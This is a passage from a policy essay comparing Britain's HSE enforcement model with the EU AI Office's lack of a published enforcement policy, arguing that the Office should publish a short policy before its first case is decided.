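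The method can be adapted. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Enforcement decision-making model* (2026) uses a similar risk gap, but its inspectors measure the gap before they deal with serious risk, whereas HSE's deal with immediate danger first. New Zealand's order may suit AI better, because an inspector can see at a glance that a lathe has no guard but needs some analysis to tell whether a server is secure.

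### The two regulators compared

| | HSE | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it supervises | A large share of Britain's employers, including more than 1,600 major-hazard sites; councils cover most shops and offices | Probably a few dozen model providers, plus some AI systems |
| Published enforcement policy | Yes; inspectors must follow the policy and use the Model as a guide | No equivalent; some statements in guidelines and web answers |
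| Power to stop an activity at once | An inspector can prohibit it, even without a breach of the law | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model urgently and hear the provider afterwards; its separate interim power is disputed |
| Publication of its actions | Registers of notices and convictions; letters usually stay private | No general duty to publish action over models; most recipients of requests are unnamed |
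| Who decides on punishment | The criminal courts | The Commission, subject to appeal to the EU courts |
| Who pays for supervision | Companies in material breach and major-hazard operators pay for inspectors' time; public funds cover much of the rest | The EU budget |

Some of these differences follow from scale. HSE receives more than 40,000 reports of safety concerns a year and needs a common method to keep its many inspectors consistent. The AI Office oversees so few providers that its senior officials could discuss every serious case together.

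The difference in who imposes fines matters more. HSE has to convince a criminal court before a company pays a fine, whereas the Commission investigates the provider, decides whether it broke the law and sets the fine itself. A court examines the decision only if the provider challenges it. The Commission therefore has a greater need than HSE to explain in advance how it chooses whom to punish.

### What the AI Office has published about enforcement

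By early December 2026, the AI Office had published no enforcement policy comparable to HSE's. The nearest equivalent is the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for providers, which cover codes of practice, supervision and enforcement in about five pages. They explain the advantages of signing the Code, but not how serious a failing must be before the Office moves from dialogue to using a formal power, or from an order to a fine. The Commission's procedural regulation sets out how the Commission conducts a case, but not which cases it should bring.

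The Office's priorities are no clearer. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the Commission's plans for the year, based on an internal document. The plans concerned which rules to write and postponed the criteria for designating models with systemic risk, which help determine which providers the Office supervises most closely. HSE, by contrast, announces its planned inspection campaigns in a public business plan each year.

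The Office wouldn't need a new law to publish a policy. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists guidelines and communications among the instruments the Office is responsible for.

### Whether the Office should publish a policy

A policy would help providers predict what the Office will do. Before the powers took effect, Christoph wrote that providers were watching to see whether the Office would send information requests routinely or only in exceptional cases. They had to watch because no document explained this. A company that knows that a probable risk of theft will lead to a formal order has a reason to fix its security before the Office asks.

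A policy would also make it easier to check that the Office treats companies equally. The providers include American, Chinese and European rivals, and each will suspect favouritism when another gets a milder response. If the Office had to record how it rated the risk and the standard in each case, a court could compare the decisions. The public could also compare them if the Office published summaries that left out the technical secrets.

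The Commission already publishes some of its enforcement policy in competition law, including guidelines on fines (2006) and on its priorities for pursuing dominant companies (2009). In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Court of Justice held that the Commission can't depart from such rules in a particular case without giving reasons that are compatible with equal treatment. Providers could therefore rely on a published enforcement policy for AI models in court, which is one reason officials might prefer not to have one.

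There are reasonable arguments for keeping full discretion. With only a few dozen providers, the Office can study each one closely, and a general scheme might lead it to ignore what makes a case unusual. AI also changes so fast that a list of thresholds could be out of date within months. Companies could also use a precise policy to work out how far they can fall short without serious consequences. If they knew that an unclear standard and a substantial gap led only to a letter, some would accept the letter and change nothing.

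But these are mainly arguments against a rigid policy, and HSE lets its inspectors depart from the Model if they record why. Gaming is less of a problem if the Office publishes the factors it considers and keeps its test questions secret. If a company carries on after a letter, that also goes on its record and should lead to a firmer response next time.

Fast change is a better argument against setting fixed technical standards than against explaining how officials make decisions. HSE can still use the 2014 version of its Model partly because the Model leaves technical details to separate guidance, which HSE can update more often. The small number of providers doesn't strengthen the case for secrecy either, since each will notice how the Office treats its competitors.

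On balance, the Office should publish a short policy without copying HSE's tables. The policy should commit officials to rating the danger before they consider how cooperative the provider has been, and to requiring urgent repairs even where the standard is too unclear for a fine. It should also explain when officials will judge a company against its own promises. The Office should publish it before the Commission decides its first case, because a later policy would look as if officials had written it to justify the result.
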